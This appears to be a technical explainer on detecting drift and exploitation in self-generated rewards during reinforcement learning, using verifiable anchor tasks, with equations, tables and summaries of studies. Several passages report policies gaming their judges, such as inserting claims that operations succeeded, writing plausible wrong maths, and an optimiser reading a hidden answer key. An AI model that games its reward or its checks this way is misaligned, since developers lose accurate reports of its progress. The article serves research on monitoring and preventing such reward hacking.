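# Using Verifiable Tasks to Detect Drift in a Model's Self-Generated Reward

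## Why a rising self-assigned score is hard to interpret

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to tasks, each answer receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

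A task is *verifiable* if a computer can work out the reward by itself, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with a key, running a program against unit tests, or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. Writing an essay, giving medical advice and proposing research are *open-ended* tasks, because several quite different answers may be good and no key exists. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers have tried to get rewards for open-ended tasks, first by having people assess answers one by one and increasingly by having language models read and grade them. A model used this way is called a *judge*, and its scores, according to the survey, remain proxies for the intended objective.

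The judge can be the policy itself or a copy of it. The reward is then *self-generated*, which is cheap because the developer doesn't need a stronger model or human graders. But the developer is also measuring the model's progress with scores from that same model. When the average score rises, the answers may have improved, or the grading may have become more lenient.

### One round of self-rewarding training

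Later work mostly builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. One round of their procedure then runs as follows.

1. A separate model, which stays the same throughout, writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
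3. The same model, now under a grading prompt, gives each answer 0 to 5 points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its scores vary from run to run, so it grades every answer three times and the average counts.
4. The best- and worst-scoring answers form a pair. If their scores tie, the pair drops out.
5. A method named direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights so that the better answer in each pair gains probability relative to the worse one.

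The updated model plays both parts in the next round, so whatever training does to the writer it does to the grader too.

After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.94% to 20.44%. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 instructions also showed improvement. But the average answer had also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues left open how much that contributed to the gains. They also left open whether their set-up allows *reward hacking*, where the policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward stands for.

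The judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. This is reassuring about how the judge orders answers, but it doesn't show whether the level of its scores has shifted. A judge that adds a point to every score ranks answers exactly as before. Such a uniform shift barely affects training, since the best and worst of four answers stay the same, but it makes the developer's progress chart misleading. An uneven shift is more serious. If the judge starts scoring long answers in particular more generously, the training pairs change and the policy learns to write longer answers.

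The judge does not improve in every replication. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the scheme on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and compared its explicit grades with the preferences implicit in its DPO training (which answers training had made more probable). The two disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly the rate expected by chance, and three rounds did not help. In support of self-rewarding, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. But the reward in their proof is the log-probability the model assigns to an answer, so the guarantee concerns the model's consistency with itself, not whether its answers are correct.

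Current systems use the same loop with finer grading. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench, each with its own list of criteria, about eleven on average. The current policy decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points add up to the reward. Ye and colleagues call this grader "a moving target" and decline to compare its rewards with those of their baseline run, because the two runs used different graders. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model family, describes an even closer link between judging and answering. For hard-to-verify tasks, the policy network itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together.

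Other developers freeze the judge. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) use a copy of the initial model to grade open-ended work throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) does the same in its baseline version of Yuan's scheme. Freezing the judge solves part of the problem.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose that some reference standard exists, say a panel of careful human graders, and that it uses the same scale as the judge. Write $S$ for the judge's mean score on the policy's answers at some point in training, $Q$ for the mean score that the reference standard would give those answers, and $L = S - Q$ for the difference. When $L$ is positive the judge is *lenient*; when it is negative the judge is *severe*. Between an earlier checkpoint 0 and a later checkpoint 1,

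$$S_1 - S_0 = (Q_1 - Q_0) + (L_1 - L_0).$$

The change in the mean score equals the change in quality plus *drift*, which is the change in the score the judge gives for the same quality. This equation is true by definition, so it cannot by itself explain why the score rose. The developer observes the change in the mean score but knows neither the change in quality nor the drift.

Drift itself has two sources. Let $J_0(y)$ and $J_1(y)$ be the scores that the earlier and the later judge give to an answer $y$, let $q(y)$ be its quality, and let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be averages over the answers of the earlier and the later policy. Then

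$$L_1 - L_0 = E_1[J_1 - J_0] + \big(E_1[J_0 - q] - E_0[J_0 - q]\big).$$

The term $E_1[J_1 - J_0]$ compares two judges on identical answers and is zero if the judge has not changed. The bracket holds the judge fixed and asks whether the new answers are of a kind that it overrates by more than it overrated the old ones. (Comparing the judges on the old answers instead would split the total slightly differently.)

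A rise in the mean score can therefore come from better work, from a changed judge, or from a policy that has found weak or wrong answers to which an unchanged judge gives high marks. Take a mean score that climbs from 6.0 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. All of these histories fit:

| What happened | Better work | Changed judge | Exploited judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
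| Softer grading of the same work | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Weak answers that suit the judge | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Large progress under a stricter judge | +2.5 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Decline behind a rising score | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

A self-assigned score can rise because the model's work improved, because the model exploited the judge, or because the judge changed. The developer should continue training in some of these cases and stop in others. A developer who has kept the old judge can measure the effect of a changed judge by having both versions score the same answers, without knowing how good the answers are. This comparison does not show which version is more accurate, and it does not separate better work from exploitation.

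### How each cause looks in practice

Some rises in a self-assigned score reflect real improvement. When Ye and colleagues had an outside model, GPT-4.1, grade their policy on the hard subset of HealthBench, its score rose from 0.147 before training to 0.500 after. GPT-4.1 is only another judge, but it did not change during the run, and it agreed with physicians more than any other grader they tested. However, the answers became less concise and less readable, which the total score does not show.

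The same experiments show how much a score can depend on the grader. Before any training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.288 on those questions when it graded itself, 0.250 when Kimi K2 graded it, and 0.147 when GPT-4.1 did. Switching the grader from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B would nearly double the score without any change to the answers.

Training can change a judge in less obvious ways. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training. The models' writing became more predictable, but on the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point. The judges did become more easily swayed by an answer's length and by where it appeared. So a check on one feature can miss a judge's shift on another.

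A judge may also change partway through an ordinary batch of work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model judge ruled on 31,980 citations, and at some point its verdicts moved towards "fabricated" and stayed there. The study attributes the shift to the judge failing to confirm citations, rather than to more fabrication by the models under test. Such drift towards severity would make a healthy policy look as if it were getting worse. A blind manual check also found the judge less accurate later on (it was right on 86% of 71 early citations and 73% of 30 later ones), but with samples that small the difference could be chance.

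Freezing the judge sets the changed-judge term to zero but does not prevent exploitation. Kwan and colleagues used a frozen judge, but without a length penalty the policy wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to favour them. A second model, which invented tasks, drifted into generic ones unrelated to its source documents until the researchers added a filter. With the penalty and the filter in place, training did work, and for one of the three models the average score from an outside grader over eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a cruder exploit. Its policy had to predict what a software environment would return, and it learned to insert remarks claiming that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. The judge's scores rose although the predictions did not improve.

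Exploits like these depend on errors that are consistently in one direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives the example of code that a judge rated 4 out of 5 and a human rated 2. It argues that an optimiser can exploit consistent leniency but not random noise. In Zhou's self-play experiments on school mathematics (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026), the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20.

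### Essays under repeated self-revision

In Zhou's experiments, an answer key revealed the gap. Open-ended work requires paid human graders instead, which Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had a model revise each of 23 personal essays written for college applications five times. The same model served as judge and author under different prompts. The judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the author rewrote it in response. The model's weights stayed fixed. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings and 92 chains of essays for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

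Twenty-three annotators with a background in the humanities provided the human scores. Three of them graded each essay against the same rubric as the models, and no annotator saw two essays from the same chain. As a further control, an "offline" copy of the judge scored each essay without the conversation that had led to it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans roughly agreed on the original essays. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline copy's scores stayed close to the human ones. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores recovered in the later rounds, so the two sets of scores no longer moved in opposite directions.

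In one chain from the paper's appendix, GPT-3.5's second revision touched up the opening paragraph and added two closing sentences about what the experience had taught the writer, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third revision left the text almost unchanged, but the score for details fell from 9 to 7. Single scores are evidently noisy, which is one reason to average over many essays.

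Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, which would be exploitation. But essays that exploited the model's general weaknesses should also have received high scores from the offline copy, and they did not. The conversation in the judge's context seems to have inflated the scores, so this looks at least partly like a change in the judge, even though its weights stayed the same. The gap between judge and human scores also lost statistical significance when author and judge saw different amounts of history. For monitoring purposes, a judge is therefore the same only if its prompt and context are also the same.

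### Anchors and the carry-over assumption

Hiring 23 annotators for every checkpoint of a training run is rarely practical, and verifiable tasks are a cheaper reference point. An *anchor* is an item of known quality that the judge scores repeatedly. It may be a stored answer that every new version of the judge re-grades (a frozen anchor) or a new answer by the current policy to a task with a hidden key (a fresh anchor). Because the key supplies $Q$ for these items, subtraction gives $L$ and leaves one unknown in the equation, but only for checkable work. Interpreting a rising score on essays or medical advice also requires the *carry-over assumption* that a shift measured on checkable work holds for open-ended work. Developers already rely on something close to this assumption. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on that model, describes continually updating the model's internal critic with answers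 to verifiable tasks, in order to ground "its more subjective judgments in verifiable data". The essay experiment gives a reason for caution. GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores rose together only on grammar and punctuation, the part of the rubric closest to having a key. An auditor who checked the judge only on that part would have found nothing wrong, even though the human scores for depth, detail and style had stopped rising or begun to fall.

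## Choosing the reference items

British exam boards use anchors to check human examiners. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose real student answers and agree what mark each should receive. The board then mixes these "seeds" at random into an examiner's ordinary work, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a UK government guide. The examiner does not know which answers are seeds and cannot see the agreed marks, as *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, explains. If the examiner gives the seeds higher marks than the agreed ones, the examiner is lenient.

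A seed is a frozen anchor. Seeds work well in exam marking because students cannot adapt to an individual examiner. But a policy in training adapts to its judge at every step and may learn to write answers unlike any in the stored set, so the developer also needs fresh anchors written by the current policy.

### What each kind of anchor can show

When two versions of a judge score the same stored answers, any systematic difference in the scores must come from the judge, because the answers haven't changed. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses this to build an alarm for commercial AI products, where the product itself may also get better or worse.

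The same property means frozen anchors can't detect exploitation. If the policy learns to give confident wrong answers because an unchanged judge overrates them, the scores on the stored answers don't change.

Fresh anchors fill this gap. At each checkpoint the current policy answers tasks with hidden keys, the judge scores the answers, and a program then compares them with the keys. But the judge's score on fresh anchors also rises when the policy gets better. Take a judge that always passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the pass rate rises from 56% to 69%, although the judge hasn't changed and nobody has exploited it. The key lets the developer sort the answers into right and wrong and see that the judge treats each group as before. (Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate is not enough. That gap falls from 16 to 9 points in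 this example, only because there are fewer wrong answers to pass.)

| Cause of a higher self-assigned score | Score on frozen anchors | Score on fresh anchors | Share of wrong fresh answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | unchanged | rises | about the same |
| More lenient judge | rises | rises | rises |
| Exploited judge | unchanged | rises | rises |

These causes occur together in real training runs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge's scores rose sharply, but scores from a stronger reference panel of models rose much less and then levelled off, so only part of the apparent progress was real.

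A frozen reference set can miss judging errors that become more common as the agent being judged gets stronger. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) collected the code patches that 35 versions of a coding agent had written for the same 250 software issues. Three fixed judges decided which patches worked, and their verdicts were checked against the projects' own tests. On the same issues, the judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. Eight versions of a different agent showed the same pattern. Yet when the judges re-graded 100 stored patches, they repeated 86% to 91% of their earlier verdicts, so a frozen set would have shown little sign of the problem.

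The tests can also be wrong. When another model checked a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had passed, it disagreed with the test result for 23% of them. The rate was about the same for strong and weak agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

Jiapeng Li did not train any agent against these judges. Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes, in which case false acceptance can grow just because agents become more capable, and the "about the same" in the table is optimistic. Whatever the cause, the judge's score misstates progress. Li recommends keeping frozen anchors but also checking a sample of current outputs with every release.

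A developer who wants to add exploits to the frozen set in advance may find few in the policy's own answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that only 19 of 174,760 answers from a policy before training fell into any of 14 families of known exploits. A developer can write such answers by hand to learn whether the judge would pass them, but not how often the policy will produce them.

### A generator that judged its own images

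Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, ran both kinds of check on models that exploited their judge and on models that also changed it. The models were image generators in which one network both produces pictures and answers questions about them. Such a network can reward itself based on how strongly it favours "Yes" when asked whether its picture matches the prompt. It uses a compressed internal version of the picture and doesn't need to render pixels, so computing the reward takes little compute.

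The main experiments used Scale-RAE, a generator with about 3.9 billion parameters. In one condition, the judge was a frozen copy of the original weights. In the other, the judge shared its weights with the generator, so each update to the generator also changed the judge. The conditions were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 2,000 steps. Under the training method, the reward could not directly push the judge towards higher scores, so any change in the shared judge was a side effect of training the generator.

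Before training, Chen and Pan built a probe of 300 prompts, each with a good and a bad picture, to serve as frozen anchors. They had the judge score the probe at every checkpoint and computed the judge's AUC, here the probability that it scores the good picture above the bad one (0.5 is chance). They measured the generator with two public benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, which test whether pictures match their prompts. For 100 prompts, three human raters also compared pictures generated before and after training, without knowing which was which.

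| | Frozen judge | Judge with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC, before and after | 0.812, 0.812 | 0.812, 0.630 |
| Change in GenEval, in points out of 100 | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Change in DPG-Bench, in points out of 100 | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Raters' preferences for the untrained model's picture, as the better match | 68% | 74% |

The judge's scores rose in both conditions while the pictures got worse. With the frozen judge, the probe's results could not change because the judge never changed. A developer who relied on the probe would have seen a steady judge while the generator's GenEval score fell by 7.6 points from 49.5. A glance at the pictures would not have revealed the problem either, because they stayed varied and well rendered, and the raters had no clear preference for either model's rendering. The errors were in actions, spatial relations and settings, and sometimes in the object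 itself, as when a white truck became a van.

With shared weights, the judge deteriorated, and its AUC fell in all five runs, to between 0.610 and 0.669. The GenEval loss may not divide neatly into 7.6 points from exploitation and 1.8 from the altered judge, because a worse judge may also be easier to exploit. The probe and the gap between the model's self-reward and outside scores are stronger evidence that the judge changed. That gap grew more in every shared-weight run than in any frozen one. But AUC depends only on how the judge orders the pictures, so it cannot reveal a uniform shift in the scores.

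A control experiment rewarded the generator for how well it could remove noise from its own pictures, a self-generated reward that doesn't concern the prompt. GenEval scores fell by only 0.3 points with frozen weights and 0.2 with shared weights. This suggests that self-reward does not automatically ruin a generator, and that the trouble arose when the model judged what its pictures showed.

Chen and Pan also tracked how well the frozen judge agreed with a panel of three outside models that predict which pictures people prefer. On the generator's current pictures, the rank correlation between judge and panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over training, even though the judge's performance on the old probe did not change. Updating the judge on its own labels didn't help for long. Agreement with the panel recovered to 0.50 after the first update, but peaked at only 0.19 after the fourth.

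### The repair

The first part of the repair replaces the judge with a locked copy after it has shared weights with the generator for 250 steps. This removed 89% of the extra divergence between self-reward and outside scores that sharing had caused. But the panel's scores still fell, because the generator could exploit the locked judge. Penalising the generator for moving away from its original state didn't solve this. Across seven penalty strengths, no run both learned enough and kept the panel's score from falling.

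The second part uses outside scores for about one in sixteen pictures. The system compares the locked judge's scores with those of the network still in training. For the prompts where the two differ most, the panel scores three of the twelve pictures, choosing those that the network in training overrates most relative to the locked judge. The panel's scores replace the self-reward for these three, and the system uses a fitted line to extend the correction to the other nine.

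With the lock alone, the GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9. The full method raised it to 60.2, compared with 56.0 when a separate model judged every picture. The outside scores account for only part of the gain, because the full method also has the judge score each picture at several levels of added noise. Without that feature and the targeted choice of pictures, the same share of outside scores gave 54.4. The full method also worked on a second generator, Show-o2, raising its score from 73.0 to 79.2, while the lock alone lowered it to 69.4.

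The panel's scores, which Chen and Pan call "external anchors", are judgments by three other models, not answer keys. The panel agreed with the majority of human raters on 76% of the pairs where there was a majority preference. A model can also exploit the panel. When the panel scored every picture and the self-reward was not used, the panel's scores rose the most, yet GenEval reached only 51.5. For language models, tasks with answer keys provide a firmer check, but only on work that has a key.

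### Composing the set

The reference set needs wrong answers to reveal leniency, and it needs right answers because a judge that rejected everything would look perfect on wrong ones alone. Wrong answers should make up the larger share if leniency is the main worry. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject. On science questions, one weak judge gave credit for 19.8% of the criteria that an answer failed to meet and denied credit for 4.4% of those that it met.

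Some of the wrong answers should be obvious, such as an empty answer or one to a different question. They are easy to make, and a judge that starts passing them has broken down. But a judge that rejects them may still be too lenient on less obvious errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against judges of school mathematics and found that the answers that fooled them were "ordinary wrong solutions". In Chen and Pan's shared-weight runs, the judge's AUC fell furthest on near misses, to 0.585, compared with 0.662 on pictures spoilt by noise. Plausible errors are easy to collect from earlier checkpoints and other models. The set should include some from stronger models, whose mistakes seem to be more convincing. Jiapeng Li's re-grading panel is a simple template, with ten right and ten wrong patches from each of five agents.

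Anchors may not need as wide a spread of difficulty as the whole test. The standard advice in testing is that they should resemble it in content, average difficulty and spread of difficulty, as Antal, Proctor and Melican note in *The Impact of Anchor Test Development on Equating Chains*. But *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating* (Sinharay and Holland, 2006) found that anchors with a narrower spread put scores on a common scale about as accurately as a miniature of the full test. *The Correlation Between the Scores of a Test and an Anchor Test* (Sinharay and Holland, 2006) found that such anchors also correlate more highly with the whole test. An item that nearly everyone gets right or wrong reveals little about differences between candidates.

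For a judge, the relevant difficulty is how hard an answer is to grade, not how hard the task is to solve. By analogy, most answers in a frozen set should be moderately hard to grade. The analogy is loose because a judge may change on only one kind of answer, so a few very easy and very hard answers are still worth including.

Fresh anchors need hard tasks as well. If the policy solves 98% of 1,000 tasks, the developer has only 20 wrong answers for measuring false acceptance. Zhou similarly notes that with pass/fail judging, the pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a very lenient judge can go unnoticed on tasks the policy nearly always solves.

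Including anchors that score close to the pass mark helps reveal small shifts in a judge's scoring. Suppose a judge passes answers that score at least 6 out of 10 and then becomes 0.4 points more generous. Only answers that used to score between 5.6 and 6 change from fail to pass. If every anchor scores around 2 or 9, the pass rate stays the same, and a developer who tracks only that rate misses the shift. Recording the scores as well as the verdicts also helps.

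These answers are also the most likely to flip by chance, and choosing them introduces a bias. An answer that scored 5.9 on one noisy grading may usually score 5.2, so its next score will tend to be lower even if the judge hasn't changed. The developer should therefore choose the answers using one grading and take the baseline from another.

Noise in the verdicts sets a rough minimum for the number of anchors. If a share $f$ of verdicts flips between two gradings by chance, the 95% margin of error for the change in pass rate over $n$ anchors is about $1.96\sqrt{f/n}$. Jiapeng Li's judges changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts on the same patches. With $f = 0.12$, the margin is about 10 percentage points for 50 anchors, 7 for 100, 5 for 200 and 3 for 400. A developer who wants to track right and wrong answers separately needs that many of each. Averaging several gradings of each answer reduces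 the noise, while repeated checks during training raise the number of anchors needed. In Yitao Li's simulations, a subtle change of judge was detected in 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and in all 60 with 200, although the larger set was also used four times as often.

Exam boards use fewer seeds for a coarser check. *Marking of examination scripts*, from the Welsh exam board WJEC, requires examiners to mark eight seeds for each item. Eight seeds can reveal that an examiner has misunderstood the mark scheme, but changing just one of eight pass/fail verdicts moves the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points.

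A larger set is better only if its items are sound. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding test items that behave differently for different groups, notes that adding stable anchors makes a comparison more precise, but unstable ones can distort the scale. An item is unstable if, for example, the model has memorised its answer. The anchors must also be separate from any examples used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code repositories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those 15 but 51.9% on the full set of 54.

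Developers should grade anchors with the same prompt and scale as the open-ended work, because wording alone can shift the scores. When Yitao Li told the same model to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure, its average scores fell by up to 0.15 on chatbot answers and 0.23 on summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who grades anchors under one prompt and essays under another could miss a shift that affects only the essays.

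This favours checkable tasks with prose answers, such as a worked explanation that ends in a number or a discussion of a case whose diagnosis is known. If the answer is only a number, the judge has almost nothing to grade for clarity and depth. The answer key shows only whether the conclusion is correct, so the developer should compare it with the judge's correctness score rather than a total that includes style.

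The key and the judge's prompt must also use the same criteria. In another of Jiapeng Li's experiments, judges had to decide whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks and followed company policy, while the reference reward checked only the final state of a database. On retail tasks, that reward put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put it almost 18 points ahead. In about a third of the Claude conversations that this judge rejected but the reference passed, the judge cited a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The database check didn't cover that rule. The judge may have been right, but it was applying a stricter standard than the key.

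**Hidden keys.** The judge should not see the answer key. With the key in view it only has to compare two answers, which it can't do with an essay, so its error rate would be a poor guide to how it grades open-ended work. It should not see earlier scores either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges a random number presented as a previous judge's score, and concluded that prior scores compromise a judge's independence. ("Anchoring" here means being swayed by a number one has seen.) The judge should also be unable to recognise a reference item, which is why exam boards mix pre-marked scripts ("seeds") into ordinary marking.

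The policy must not see the keys either, or its accuracy on fresh anchors stops measuring ability. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that found and read the answer key. The affected runs showed perfect scores, while clean runs had scored between 35% and 89%. When the policy and judge share weights, a key that leaks into the training data reaches both. The developer should therefore store the keys outside the training environment and keep the frozen answers out of the training data.

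## Measuring leniency where the right answer is known

A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts can make two kinds of mistake: passing a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. With a hidden key, a developer can count both and find out how much of the pass rate reflects correct work. (Graded scores need other methods.)

### Splitting up the pass rate

Let $EM$ ("exact match") be the policy's accuracy, the share of its answers that agree with the key. Let $T$ be the share of right answers that the judge passes, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it passes, which is the false-acceptance rate. The overall pass rate is then

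$$p = EM \cdot T + (1 - EM) \cdot F.$$

Before training, the model in Zhou's self-play experiments got 20.9% of its school mathematics problems right. The judge passed 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.$$

Out of every 1,000 answers, the judge passed 716, and 515 of those were wrong.

The *judge–truth gap* is the pass rate minus the accuracy:

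$$p - EM = (1 - EM)\,F - EM\,(1 - T).$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are right but fail. The gap is at most $1 - EM$, the share of wrong answers, because $F$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative. In the example, the gap is 0.507 and its upper limit is 0.791.

A judge can have a gap of zero and still be inaccurate. If half the answers are right and the judge passes 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, its pass rate is 50%, which matches the share of right answers, but 30% of its verdicts are wrong.

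The difference $T - F$, the judge's *discrimination*, affects what the policy learns. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is $(T - F)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy learns to give right answers when discrimination is positive, drifts when it is zero, and learns to give wrong answers when it is negative.

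This result assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. The damage can be much greater if the policy learns what triggers a false pass. *Checking the Checkers* cites an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". By the end, the policy got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

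### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou's main experiment used the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then used a grading prompt to score every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Each DPO training pair consisted of a passed and a rejected answer to the same question. Zhou then used the policy's answers to 1,319 separate test questions as fresh anchors, comparing each final answer with a key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

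Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the policy's reasoning mode and having it return only a final answer and a short trace. The policy got four in five problems wrong, which left plenty of room for its self-generated reward to exceed its actual accuracy.

With accuracy flat, the average pass rate over three runs rose to 0.938, as mentioned earlier, and the gap reached 0.735, close to its ceiling. In the run with the smallest effect, the rates were as follows (the accuracy after training is the average of the three runs):

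| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Right answers passed | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Wrong answers passed | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Resulting pass rate | 0.716 | 0.918 |

A developer can split the change in the pass rate into three parts. With subscript 0 for before and 1 for after,

$$p_1 - p_0 = (EM_1 - EM_0)(T_0 - F_0) + EM_1 (T_1 - T_0) + (1 - EM_1)(F_1 - F_0).$$

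The three terms are the effects of changes in accuracy, in how the judge treats right answers, and in how it treats wrong answers. Here they are −0.002, 0.000 and +0.203, so the whole rise came from the judge passing more wrong answers.

To see how much of this was exploitation, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers to 128 of the test questions, produced before and after training. The frozen judge's false-acceptance rate was 0.65 on the earlier answers and 0.89 on the later ones, so exploitation alone can account for most of the rise.

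The wrong answers that the judge passed were shorter on average than those it had passed before training. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which trained small policies against separate, frozen judges, gives a similar example from a problem about how many pictures three children drew in total. A judge with seven billion parameters passed an answer that correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

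As a control, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded the policy for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap barely changed. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward, not DPO, caused the inflation. Training for longer didn't help either. Over five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy changed by 0.024, less than the standard deviation of 0.035 between runs.

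### Stricter judges and panels

For a second opinion, Zhou asked judges that took no part in the training to grade the same answers. Some were from other model families, and others were larger models from the same family.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before and after self-play | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651, 0.906 | 0.313, 0.059 |
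| Qwen3-14B | 0.569, 0.766 | 0.377, 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480, 0.568 | 0.270, 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764, 0.918 | 0.207, 0.051 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.438, 0.552 | 0.311, 0.086 |

After self-play, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though it passed an answer only if all three judges did. If the judges had erred independently, it would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%. The rate was higher because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, which Zhou attributes to all three responding to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, the chance that all of them pass it is at least the product of their separate rates. An answer plausible enough to be accepted by every judge will pass under any voting rule.

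Training with the panel's verdict as the reward only taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel's false-acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the reward rose from 56% to 85%, and accuracy did not change.

Wrong answers that fool one judge do not always fool another. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found little or no transfer to a Llama judge from wrong answers that had fooled a small Qwen judge. Answers that had fooled larger Qwen judges transferred in part. It also found that the larger judge in each model family was fooled less. Late in training, the best judge passed about half of the wrong answers, while the others passed between 76% and 99%. A stronger judge therefore helps, but half is still a high rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) adds that a judge can be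 excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching those its own generator tends to make, which is another reason to use fresh anchors.

Another option is to raise the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, but this can make the judge too severe. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". At its default threshold, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted as many answers as were correct under the answer key, which makes the judge–truth gap zero by construction. Llama-3.1-8B then gave a third as many wrong answers after training, while earning nearly the same reward under the answer key. But it also refused to name 42% of the former states' capitals that it had previously got right.

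The cause was a few wrong verdicts. The 750 training questions included twelve former-state capitals that the model answered correctly. At the strictest threshold, the judge rejected eleven of those answers, and the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when "I don't know" was blocked. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss. Yue and Vance found that the problem did not show up in accuracy and abstention rates. A developer should therefore break down $T$, as well as $F$, by kind of question.

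### Beyond small models with suppressed reasoning

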